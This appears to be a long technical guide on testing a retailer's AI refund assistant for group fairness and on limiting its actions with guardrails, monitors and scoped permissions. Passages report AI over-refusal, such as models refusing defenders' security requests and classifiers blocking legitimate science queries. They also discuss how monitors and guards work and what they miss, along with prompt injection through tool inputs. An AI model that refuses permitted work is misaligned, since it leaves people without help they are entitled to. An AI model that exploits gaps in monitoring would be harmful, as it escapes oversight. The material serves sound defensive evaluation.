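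Real audits fall far short of such numbers. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risks, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500. The smallest subgroup, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that when a subgroup has only a handful of people, even the largest possible disparity may not be conclusive evidence.

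A test that finds no significant gap in a small group is therefore very weak evidence that no gap exists. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 15 percentage points in its data. The method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends reporting an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved. Testers can then collect more data, merge similar groups, or examine how the system reaches its decisions and which features it uses. The retailer, for example, could spend an afternoon checking its prompt and policy documents for rules that treat foreign addresses differently, without needing a sample.

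### Searching for the groups that fail

Testers can focus on groups where failures seem likely instead of testing all groups equally. But if they choose each case based on earlier results and stop when they like, the usual significance tests are invalid, because someone who keeps checking will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that remains valid when testers work this way.

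Their hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size reaches a minimum average score. In their experiments, the minimum size was 5% of all inputs. The auditor tries to disprove the hypothesis by betting against it:

1. Start with a stake of 1, and choose a group that seems likely to fail.
2. Draw a random case from that group and score the system's reply.
3. Multiply the stake by the probability of that result at the success rate the auditor suspects, divided by its probability at the required minimum.
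4. If the stake reaches 20, reject the hypothesis. Otherwise choose a group again, the same one or another.

Suppose the required success rate is 90% and the auditor suspects the actual rate is 70%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. In a group that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the auditor cannot expect to gain, whichever groups they choose and whenever they stop. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the group succeeds only 70% of the time, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

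Zhou and colleagues first used a set of science questions to simulate a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could establish it in 15–25 cases. They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories of information. An automated auditor that was given only the queries learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best version of the test rejected the hypothesis more often, and with fewer cases, than all the versions with a sampling plan fixed in advance, except one whose plan used prior knowledge of the weak categories.

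Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. The researchers let the auditor spend a set budget of tests before asking whether the search has failed. If the groups chosen after that point do well, the system has passed this audit. A pass supports a claim about all groups only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists. In the simulations, auditors using weak strategies often passed systems with a planted fault.

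The method has some drawbacks for the retailer. Polish conversations make up only 2% of the traffic, so a minimum group size of 5% would leave them out unless they were part of a larger failing group. Any set of conversations that meets the minimum size counts as a group, including the hardest 5%, so the required score has to be low enough for the system to reach even on those. The test also checks only that each group reaches a minimum score, so a system that succeeds 91% of the time with one group and 99% with another would pass at 90% despite the gap. Most importantly, somebody still has to score each reply.

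### Scoring by people and by other models

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which the foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's IMDA, matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Model judges scored outputs in 14 of the projects and human reviewers in 13, often to check the model judges' scores. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows how testers work but not how well the systems performed.

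A score needs an exact definition of what it measures. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports everything in the output or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the refund assistant promises the money by Friday and the policy mentions no dates, the reply passes only under the second definition. The score also depends on how much weight each fact gets. A judge may weight every fact in a medical summary equally, even though a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report should make the whole summary unacceptable.

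Changi General Hospital reduced the need for a judge in its testing. Its system summarises patients' medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient afterwards. At first, the testers compared the final text with an expert's version, a comparison that a model judge can score. They then added two checks inside the system. One compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's list. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline and compared the result with the system's recommendation. Ordinary scripts could do both checks, because the facts and the recommendation have correct answers however the summary is worded. The hospital had historical records to test with, but they needed some new annotation first.

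The refund assistant's replies also contain checkable parts, such as the order number, the amount, the deadline and the policy clause. The team can compare ordinary error rates for these parts across groups. Deciding whether a refusal was polite or an explanation was clear still takes judgement.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves alone. Suppose that the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and that it flags 5% of replies as containing a false statement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

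true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated true rate here is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. In 1,000 replies, about 26 are bad, and the judge flags 21 of them along with 29 of the 974 good ones. More than half of its flags are false alarms, and the raw rate of 5% is almost twice the true rate.

To estimate the two error rates, people have to label some replies, and the number they label limits the precision of the result. If people labelled 1,000 good and 100 bad replies, the retailer could only narrow the true rate to between about 1.2% and 4.0%, even if the judge had scored a million others. Lee and colleagues also assume that the people agree on each label or have a rule for settling disagreements. For a question such as whether a refusal was polite enough, the result may depend mostly on that assumption.

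Suppose the judge's specificity is 97% for replies to English speakers but 95% for replies to Polish speakers, and 2.6% of replies are bad in both groups. The judge flags 5.0% of the first group and 7.0% of the second. This gap of about two points comes entirely from the judge's errors. If the team corrects both figures with the English error rates, the gap widens to 2.6% against 5.1%, because dividing by 0.77 enlarges the false gap too.

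Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake in comparisons between models. He calls it shared calibration, and in one of his cases it made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. In his simulations, the correction could do more harm than leaving the judge's scores alone. The same algebra applies to groups of users, so the retailer needs separate human labels for each group, and about 1,500 good replies per group just to tell a specificity of 97% from one of 95%.

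A difference of this size is plausible. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer. The models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English.

Spelling can have a similar effect. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether 3,822 responses favoured one of two people in a way that could reflect a stereotype. They then added typos, informal spelling or missing punctuation and asked again. With a realistic mixture of all three, GPT-5.4 changed 2.1% of its verdicts, and the oldest and least stable judge, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 12.3%. Most changes were from neutral to biased, outnumbering those in the other direction by up to 120 to one. The study did not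 test whether the verdicts were correct. Still, a judge that reads customers' messages along with the replies may report more problems for a group that types more informally, even when the assistant has treated everybody alike.

### Changing only the group cue

Testers don't need a correct answer if they send the system the same message twice, changing only a cue to the customer's group, and compare the replies. They also don't have to guess which group a customer belongs to, because they choose the cue.

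The two replies need to be read together because bias may not be visible in either one alone. In an example from Healey and colleagues, a model was told that parents had rejected a preschool teacher who had many negative reviews. When the teacher was a woman, the model declined to call her a bad teacher on that evidence, which seems reasonable by itself. When the teacher was a man, it called him a bad teacher on the same evidence. Trained raters who read answers singly worked slowly and disagreed about such cases. Untrained workers who saw the pairs side by side could identify the bias reliably, and the whole process took a fifth of the time.

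The largest practical example here comes from social care. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a gender-swapped version of each. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between genders on any measure. Google's Gemma used more words about physical health (15,065 against 14,391) and mental health (3,623 against 3,351) for men than for women. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

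Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. Across all four models, he found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. Councils allocate care by need, so these omissions could deprive women of services, though the study did not follow any decisions staff made from the summaries.

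Measuring the tone of the summaries was harder. Rickman dropped one of three automatic sentiment scorers because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender had changed. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09). The word counts and paired examples are therefore stronger evidence than the sentiment scores.

Counting words can miss differences in meaning, and two replies to the same message will differ somewhat by chance. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called FiSCo. It collects several replies for each group, for example by using a range of male names and then a range of female ones. For every pair of replies, a model splits each reply into claims and checks whether the other reply supports them. The pair's similarity is the share of claims that are supported. FiSCo then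 compares the average similarity of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group, using Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. If replies to male names resemble each other more than they resemble replies to female names, the name is probably affecting the content.

With ten replies per group, there are 100 pairs of replies between groups and 90 within them. On artificial cases where the researchers knew which sets of replies should differ, FiSCo was right 70% of the time, and the best alternative 67%. The researchers then applied FiSCo to nine models, all now old. The share of prompts with a significant difference between groups ranged from 5% for gender with Claude 3 Sonnet to 37% for race with Mistral 7B.

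At the significance level that Xu and colleagues used, a sound test would flag about 5% of prompts for a model that treated everyone alike, so the lowest of these shares may be due to chance alone. The test also treats 190 pairs of replies as separate evidence, although they all come from the same 20 replies, which probably makes it flag too many prompts. FiSCo detects that replies differ but not which group got the better ones, so somebody still has to read them.

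All swap tests measure only the effect of the cue, but real groups differ in many other ways, including what they ask about and how they phrase it. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts because they would not make sense after a swap, so the study does not show how the models handle them. Dialect is especially difficult to imitate. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most benchmarks create dialect text by converting standard English, which underestimates the effects of real dialect. If the retailer only replaces "Emma" with "Agnieszka" in English messages, it will not learn how the assistant handles Polish.

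### Comparing decisions instead of prose

An agent's actions are easier to compare than its words. The payment log records whether the refund assistant paid, how much it paid, and whether it passed the case to a colleague, so no judge has to interpret what it did.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues used this approach for medicine in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The models produced over 1.7 million recommendations on matters such as urgency, tests and treatment. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for those with low incomes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended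 a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

This design also needs fewer outputs because the two versions of each case are otherwise identical. Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 pairs of refund requests that differ only in the name, and the assistant makes the same decision for both names in 970 of them. In 24 of the other 30 pairs, it pays only the customer with the English name, and in 6 it pays only the customer with the Polish name. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 such tests. The refund rates for the two names differ by 1.8 percentage points. The retailer would need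 about 4,700 conversations per group to detect the same gap between separate groups of real customers with refund rates of 10% and 11.8%.

The same kind of count works for hiring. In the Singapore pilot, the testers of a tool that screens job candidates used impact ratios by sex, race, and the two combined. An impact ratio is normally the share of a group that the system selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate.

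These comparisons miss everything the system writes along the way. Two customers may both get $30, one with an apology and the other with a warning about abuse of the returns policy. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on career advice in which politeness, hedging and negative framing varied with the user's demographic group. The words can matter more than the action, because a customer who is told that no refund is possible may give up without requesting one, and the log then contains no decision to compare.

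### Calibrating confidence for each group

Some systems attach a confidence score to each claim they make. The scores are calibrated if about 90% of the claims with a score of 90% are true. Calibration can hold overall but fail for every group. If 95% of those claims are true in replies to one group and 85% in replies to a second group of equal size, the average is still 90%. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) constructed such cases, in which the errors cancel out and a check of the scores alone cannot detect them.

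Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Text Generation*, found that the scores for biographies written by language models were accurate over the whole dataset but not within subgroups, such as biographies of women. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring the scores to be accurate within each of many groups, which may overlap. One method is to find a group whose scores are inaccurate, adjust them, and repeat until no such group remains. Liu and Wu applied the same idea to conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to give a guarantee for a whole text instead of a single claim. In both cases, using information about subgroups improved the results within them and kept the overall guarantee.

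Calibrated scores would help decide which of the refund assistant's replies a person should check, but they don't make the replies equally accurate for every group. If the assistant is right 95% of the time with English speakers and 70% of the time with Polish speakers, and its scores reflect this, it is perfectly calibrated for both. The method also needs known groups and claims that people have marked true or false, so it cannot replace ground truth where there is none.

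### When a difference is fair, and when equality is not enough

A gap in any of these measures does not by itself show unfairness. A customer who writes in Polish should get a reply in Polish, and a customer in a country with stronger consumer rights may be owed a refund that others are not. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on criminal sentencing, also separates bias from inconsistency. A model may give different sentences for identical inputs, which is unfair to individuals but need not disadvantage any group.

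Deciding whether a difference is justified requires a standard from outside the comparison. Omar's study used clinical guidelines. A doctor might have good reason to plan different follow-up care for a homeless patient, so it matters that the researchers found no clinical reason for the differences. *LLMs on Trial* used the sentences that human judges had imposed, and measured whether the models came closer to them for some groups than for others. That standard is more questionable, since the judges may have been biased too.

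Answers can also be equal across groups but wrong. If the refund assistant tells every customer that they have 14 days to return an item when the policy allows 30, a swap test will find no difference between groups. The harm may still be unequal, because customers who live far from a post office are more likely to miss the shorter deadline. A swap test can detect shared errors only if someone also scores the answers for correctness. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* combined the two methods. It swapped the gender in 50 real patient notes, asked GPT-4o for possible diagnoses, and compared these with the patients' diagnoses when they left hospital.

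It makes sense for the retailer to claim a maximum error rate for each group it can identify, rather than equality between groups. For example, it might claim that at most 3 in 100 Polish conversations contain a false statement about the policy. By the zero-failure bound, 100 randomly chosen Polish conversations without an error would support this claim, and a Polish-speaking reviewer could read them in an afternoon. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed the 20% failure rate hidden in the overall figure, though it could not show that Polish and English speakers get equally good service. Differences too small for the sample to detect may show up later, when the retailer compares refund decisions by language in live use.

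## Filtering what the system writes

The retailer's guardrails run on every live message, so their mistakes affect the service, and the retailer has to measure them too.

### From the customer's message to the reply

Six kinds of control can apply to a message as it moves through the system. Instructions and required formats do not inspect text, so they are not strictly guardrails, but developers usually group them with the others.

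| Control | What it does in the refund assistant | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Stops a customer's message before the model reads it | Only if it uses written rules |
| Instructions | Tell the model what to write and what to avoid | No |
| Required format | Forces a refund request into fixed fields | Yes |
| Rule-based check | Blocks a reply that contains a listed phrase | Yes |
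| Trained classifier | Scores how likely a reply is to break the policy | No |
| Second model as reviewer | Reads the reply against a written policy and gives a verdict | No |

A deterministic control applies a written rule the same way every time, though the rule may be a bad one. A trained classifier may also give the same text the same score every time, but it learned its categories from examples, so it can misclassify a text.

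Filtering the input saves compute, because the main model never runs on a blocked message. But the filter has less information, because there is no reply yet. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter with two thresholds. It rejects messages with a high harmfulness score. If the score is in a middle range, the filter lets the model answer and then checks the answer. In one configuration, the filter rejected 698 harmful prompts at the input, along with 24 harmless ones. The model refused only three more of the harmless prompts, so most of the wrongful refusals came from the filter.

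Models follow instructions most of the time. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. On average, the models kept to the developer's instructions against a user's contrary request 84.6% of the time, and to the user's task against contrary instructions in a tool's output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. When users' requests conflicted with the developer's instructions, the models were worst at respecting limits on which tools they could call, which is the kind of rule the retailer most needs them to follow.

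Adding rules also makes it harder for a model to obey all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays that each had to follow 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay obeyed every one. A team that adds a rule to the prompt after each incident can expect the model to break some of the older ones.

A required format is much more dependable. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the format, which is called constrained decoding. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), this raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 100% for all five models, from between 79% and 93%. It fixed errors such as a missing field or a price written as text instead of a number. It does not fix what *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema",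 such as a correctly formatted refund request that would pay the wrong customer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding did not make the Llama and Mistral models' tool calls any more accurate, because their format was already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct ones by only 5.5.

Rule-based checks search the text for listed phrases or patterns. If the retailer bans "guaranteed refund", the check will stop every reply that contains those words, including "we cannot offer a guaranteed refund". It will miss "you will definitely get your money back". Rules work better on the parts of a reply that software can compare with the order record, such as the order number and the amount.

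Trained classifiers can detect a false promise in wording that nobody listed. *guardscope* (2026) mentions several, including Llama Guard, a language model for screening, and LlamaFirewall, which combines detectors for different risks. Their error rates depend heavily on the text. The classifier in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless replies in one test set and 56.3% in another. Training it to catch more harmful requests in disguised wording often made it block more harmless requests in similar wording. The classifiers in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7–5.1% of users' harmless queries and 2.3–2.8% of harmless replies in real text traffic.

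A second language model can apply a policy written in ordinary English and take context into account, but it may block far too much. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), a general model acting as judge blocked 17–54% of harmless work on six benchmarks. This lowered accuracy on the coding benchmark by 24.4 percentage points. A dedicated classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, blocked none of the same work, but that result does not show how much harmful material it would have caught.

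Large developers combine these controls in stages to save compute. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic runs a very lightweight check on all traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger classifier. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI has used a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the response. In such a design, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. Determined attackers have defeated published filters, so a low error rate on ordinary traffic does not show how well a filter will perform under attack.

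### Why no filter can be perfect for every policy

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies it can never eliminate them. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings of text. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes by either blocking or passing the output. A guard can easily stop every forbidden output by blocking everything, or pass every permitted output by passing everything. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

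The theorem concerns a model that could emit any finite string. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can take any string and always finish with the right answer to whether the policy forbids it. If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the guard. The proof in the other direction takes four steps:

1. Suppose that an exact guard exists, and pick any string.
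2. Go through the possible prompts and the model's possible random choices until one combination produces that string. The search must end, because the model can emit every string.
3. Give the guard that prompt and that string. The guard is exact, so its verdict is right.
4. These steps amount to an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm can exist, then neither can the exact guard.

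Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A simple program can find banned phrases by reading a text once, but whether a program would be harmful when run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Suppose the policy forbids any program that would delete the customer database. Take any program M, and write a second program that simulates M without touching anything else and then, if M finishes, deletes the database. The second program is harmful exactly when M finishes. A guard that always judged correctly whether a program was harmful could therefore be used to determine whether any program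 will finish, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Running M first does not solve the problem, because even if M is still running after a year, it might finish later.

Amer and colleagues set out the theorem's limits. A system with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, so an exact guard exists for it, even if it is only a complete list of what to block. For an undecidable policy, though, no general method can produce the right guard for every maximum length. The theorem also does not apply to programs that must stop within a known number of steps, because one can run them in isolation and see what they do.

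The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. Nearly everything a model writes in practice belongs to some finite set of strings, so a guard that passed only the permitted members of that set would let nothing forbidden through and would rarely block anything permitted. Somebody would still have to find out which members are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every finite set.

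The refund assistant writes short replies and no programs, so the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for it. The retailer's problem is that nobody has defined "a false statement about the refund policy" precisely enough for a program to check. The theorem matters more when a supplier promises perfect enforcement of any policy a customer might write, because no supplier can keep that promise. Amer and colleagues recommend stating rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The retailer's measured claim already has this form for ordinary traffic but lacks a stated adversary.

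### Why a monitor can be exact

A guard has to predict what a program will do, whereas a monitor checks each action just before it happens and can stop the program. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor is exact, meaning that it prevents every listed action and never stops a program that keeps to the permitted ones. In the database example, the monitor works whether or not M finishes. If M runs for ever, the program never tries to delete anything. If M finishes, the next action is the deletion, and the monitor blocks it.

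This guarantee holds only if somebody has listed the harmful actions, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one in time. If an agent could reach the payment system by a second route that the monitor did not cover, the guarantee would fail.

The violation must also be the action itself. If it is in the content the action delivers, as with a misleading email, the monitor has to assess the text first, which is as difficult as it is for a guard. A filter on the final reply cannot replace a monitor, because the agent may already have issued the refund by the time the filter checks the reply.

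### When bad messages are rare

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their purpose. A language model reads each user message and each final reply, compares it with a description of the agent's purpose, and answers "allow" or "block". The researchers tested five versions on 2,000 turns (single messages from a user or an agent) involving four kinds of agent. They counted 996 turns as bad because they were attacks or fell outside the agent's job, such as a travel request sent to a banking agent.

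| What the guardrail had to go on | Bad turns missed (of 996) | Good turns blocked (of 1,004) |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 249 | 37 |
| A list of permitted requests and replies | 99 | 37 |
| The same list, revised after studying its errors | 47 | 36 |
| A list of forbidden requests and replies only | 488 | 87 |
| Permitted and forbidden lists together | 20 | 82 |

The list of forbidden requests and replies caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the requests outside the agent's job, because it described attacks and not the job. The revised list of permitted requests and replies missed 4.7% of bad turns and blocked 3.6% of good ones. Pal and colleagues had revised it after looking at mistakes on the same benchmark, which could have made these error rates too low. When they repeated the revision and scored the new list on turns they had not used to revise it,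 the rates were similar.

On the benchmark, about 96% of the revised version's blocks were correct. But half of the benchmark's turns were bad, and a real service should see far fewer. Suppose that 1 turn in 1,000 is bad. A million turns then contain 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 good ones, and at the benchmark's error rates the guardrail would produce:

- missed bad turns: 1,000 × 47/996 ≈ 47
- correct blocks: 1,000 − 47 = 953
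- wrongful blocks: 999,000 × 36/1,004 ≈ 36,000

Only about 1 block in 39 would be correct. The guardrail's error rates are the same as on the benchmark, but there are now so many good turns that even a small error rate on them produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Most blocks would be correct only if more than about 3.6% of turns were bad.

The scarcity of bad turns also changes which version is best. Using both lists would reduce the misses from 47 to 20 but raise wrongful blocks from about 36,000 to 82,000. The guardrail would block about 1,700 more good turns for each additional bad turn it stopped.

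The good turns in a benchmark may be harder or easier to classify than real ones. Uber reports that in production its guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of good interactions and wrongly allows under 2% of bad ones. At those limits, if 1,000 turns in a million were bad, the guardrail would block about 10,000 good turns and 980 bad ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports much higher rates of wrongful blocking. It examined filters that read a model's internal activations, and the main ones blocked most of the harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic. A customer asking how to report fraud makes that kind of request, but the test cannot show how common such requests are in real use.

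If the refund assistant's conversations have ten turns each (an invented figure), a million turns is one month's traffic. With Uber's benchmark rates and independent errors, about three in ten conversations would contain at least one wrongful block. A second check on every turn the first one blocks would help, because 2.6% of those turns are bad, compared with 0.1% of all turns. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, wrongful blocks would fall from 36,000 to about 1,300, while misses would rise from 47 to 92. Independence is a strong assumption, since both checks may make mistakes on the same wording.

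Speed also limits the choice of guardrail, because the user waits while it runs. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to take under 100 milliseconds. The model it chose took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100% of legitimate queries, but let through 15% of a set of general attacks. A larger model let through only 7% of those attacks, but took 150 milliseconds and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate queries.

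### What over-blocking costs

If staff spend five minutes (another invented figure) on each of the 36,000 wrongful blocks, the retailer pays for 3,000 hours of work a month. Some customers will give up instead, including some who are owed money.

Anthropic deliberately accepted heavy over-blocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered the blocked queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model.

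The refusals would hardly have affected users in most fields, but they affected scientists a great deal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once with a weaker model answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

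Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model by about 85%. More work could therefore have prevented much of the early over-blocking, although Anthropic expects that some will always remain. The over-blocking also hurt Anthropic commercially. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told the news site Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

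An earlier generation of Anthropic's filters also hindered specialists most. The filters increased refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, as *Exstill* notes. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

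Computer security has the same problem, because defenders use the vocabulary of attackers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which students protect live computer systems. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack, but none of those about reading logs. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". These refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate filter, but a filter that relies on similar cues could go wrong in the same way. At the retailer, a customer whose card has been stolen may write much like the fraudsters the filter is meant to stop.

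Amer and colleagues add that over-blocking can itself be unsafe, since a filter may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs, though they do not claim that any particular filter has done so. They argue that a safety assessment should count harm from blocked outputs as well as permitted ones. Anthropic's caution is easier to defend when the feared harm is a biological weapon than it would be for a refund. The retailer's payment limits already cap the financial loss from a missed message, so the retailer can use a more lenient filter and pass doubtful messages to staff instead of refusing them.

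### Proof that a filter ran

People who use another company's agent usually cannot tell whether it has a guardrail at all. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to prove that it does without revealing how the agent works:

1. The developer loads an open-source guardrail into an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware records a fingerprint of the guardrail's code.
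2. The developer's private agent runs inside the same area, and the guardrail checks its inputs and outputs.
3. For each reply, the hardware signs a document that contains the code's fingerprint and another fingerprint of the message and the reply.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the published code and the text they received.

The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100, and the check detected every change. Running the system in the isolated area made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25–38% slower. Users still have to trust the cloud provider whose hardware signs the document.

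A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail's verdict can still be wrong. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases, so nearly half could have passed with a valid proof. Of the cases it flagged, 41% were safe. The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can study it for weaknesses. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

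The proof is still useful evidence for the narrow claim that a known version of the filter checked a particular reply. Without evidence of this kind, the filter's test results would mean little, because the filter might have been switched off. To support its claim about false statements, the retailer would also need the filter's error rates on its own customers' conversations, in both Polish and English.

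## Limiting what the system can do

A filter can lower the chance that the refund assistant issues a wrong refund, but it does not cap the size of that refund. In the first design, the shared staff account can refund any amount on any order. The retailer cannot make its bounded claim until its engineers limit what the assistant can do.

### From a list of actions to a list of permissions

The work has five steps:

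1. List every action that the agent's credentials allow, including those nobody intends it to take.
2. Rank each action by the harm it could do, how easily the retailer could reverse it, and how far untrusted material can influence it.
3. Remove every tool that the task does not need.
4. Limit the remaining tools by data, amount, rate and time.
5. Have software outside the model check every call against those limits.

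The list of possible actions has to start from the credentials because the prompt covers only the actions the developers had in mind. If the shared account also lets staff issue vouchers or export customer lists, the list of actions has to include those too.

The team uses IMDA's risk factors again for the ranking. A mistake is worse when the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, when it can make changes that are hard to reverse, and when there is little tolerance for error. Mistakes become more likely with more autonomy, a more complex task and more contact with outside systems. Outside systems affect both severity and likelihood because an agent can leak data to them and can also pick up a prompt injection from them.

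IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping an agent's workflow to see where untrusted data can travel. In the refund assistant, the model reads the customer's message before it makes its first tool call, so the message can influence every call in the conversation. The team's ranking, with the most serious action first, looks like this:

| Action | Worst harm | Can the retailer reverse it? | What the customer supplies |
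|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an order | A fraudster receives a large sum | Rarely, once the money has left | The order and the reason |
| Change a delivery address | Goods go to a thief | Only before dispatch | The new address |
| Open an order | A stranger learns where a customer lives | No | The order number |
| Send a reply | A customer relies on a false promise | Partly, with a correction | The question |
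| Look up the refund policy | Almost none | Nothing to reverse | Search words |

The team ranks by worst harm rather than average harm because an attacker can choose which case to exploit. The system might refund the wrong $30 order by mistake, but a fraudster who knew how to trick it would pick the most expensive order available.

Changing an address is second in the table. The task does not require it, and customers can already do it on their account page. The team therefore removes the tool, so nobody has to limit, monitor or test it.

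The security organisation OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent that can do more than it should, and divides it into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The first design has all three, because the address tool is unnecessary, the shared account has unnecessary permissions, and the assistant can pay large refunds with no independent check. The distinction is useful because each fault has a different remedy. Removing the address tool does not limit the size of refunds, and a human check on large refunds does not stop the assistant from reading other people's orders.

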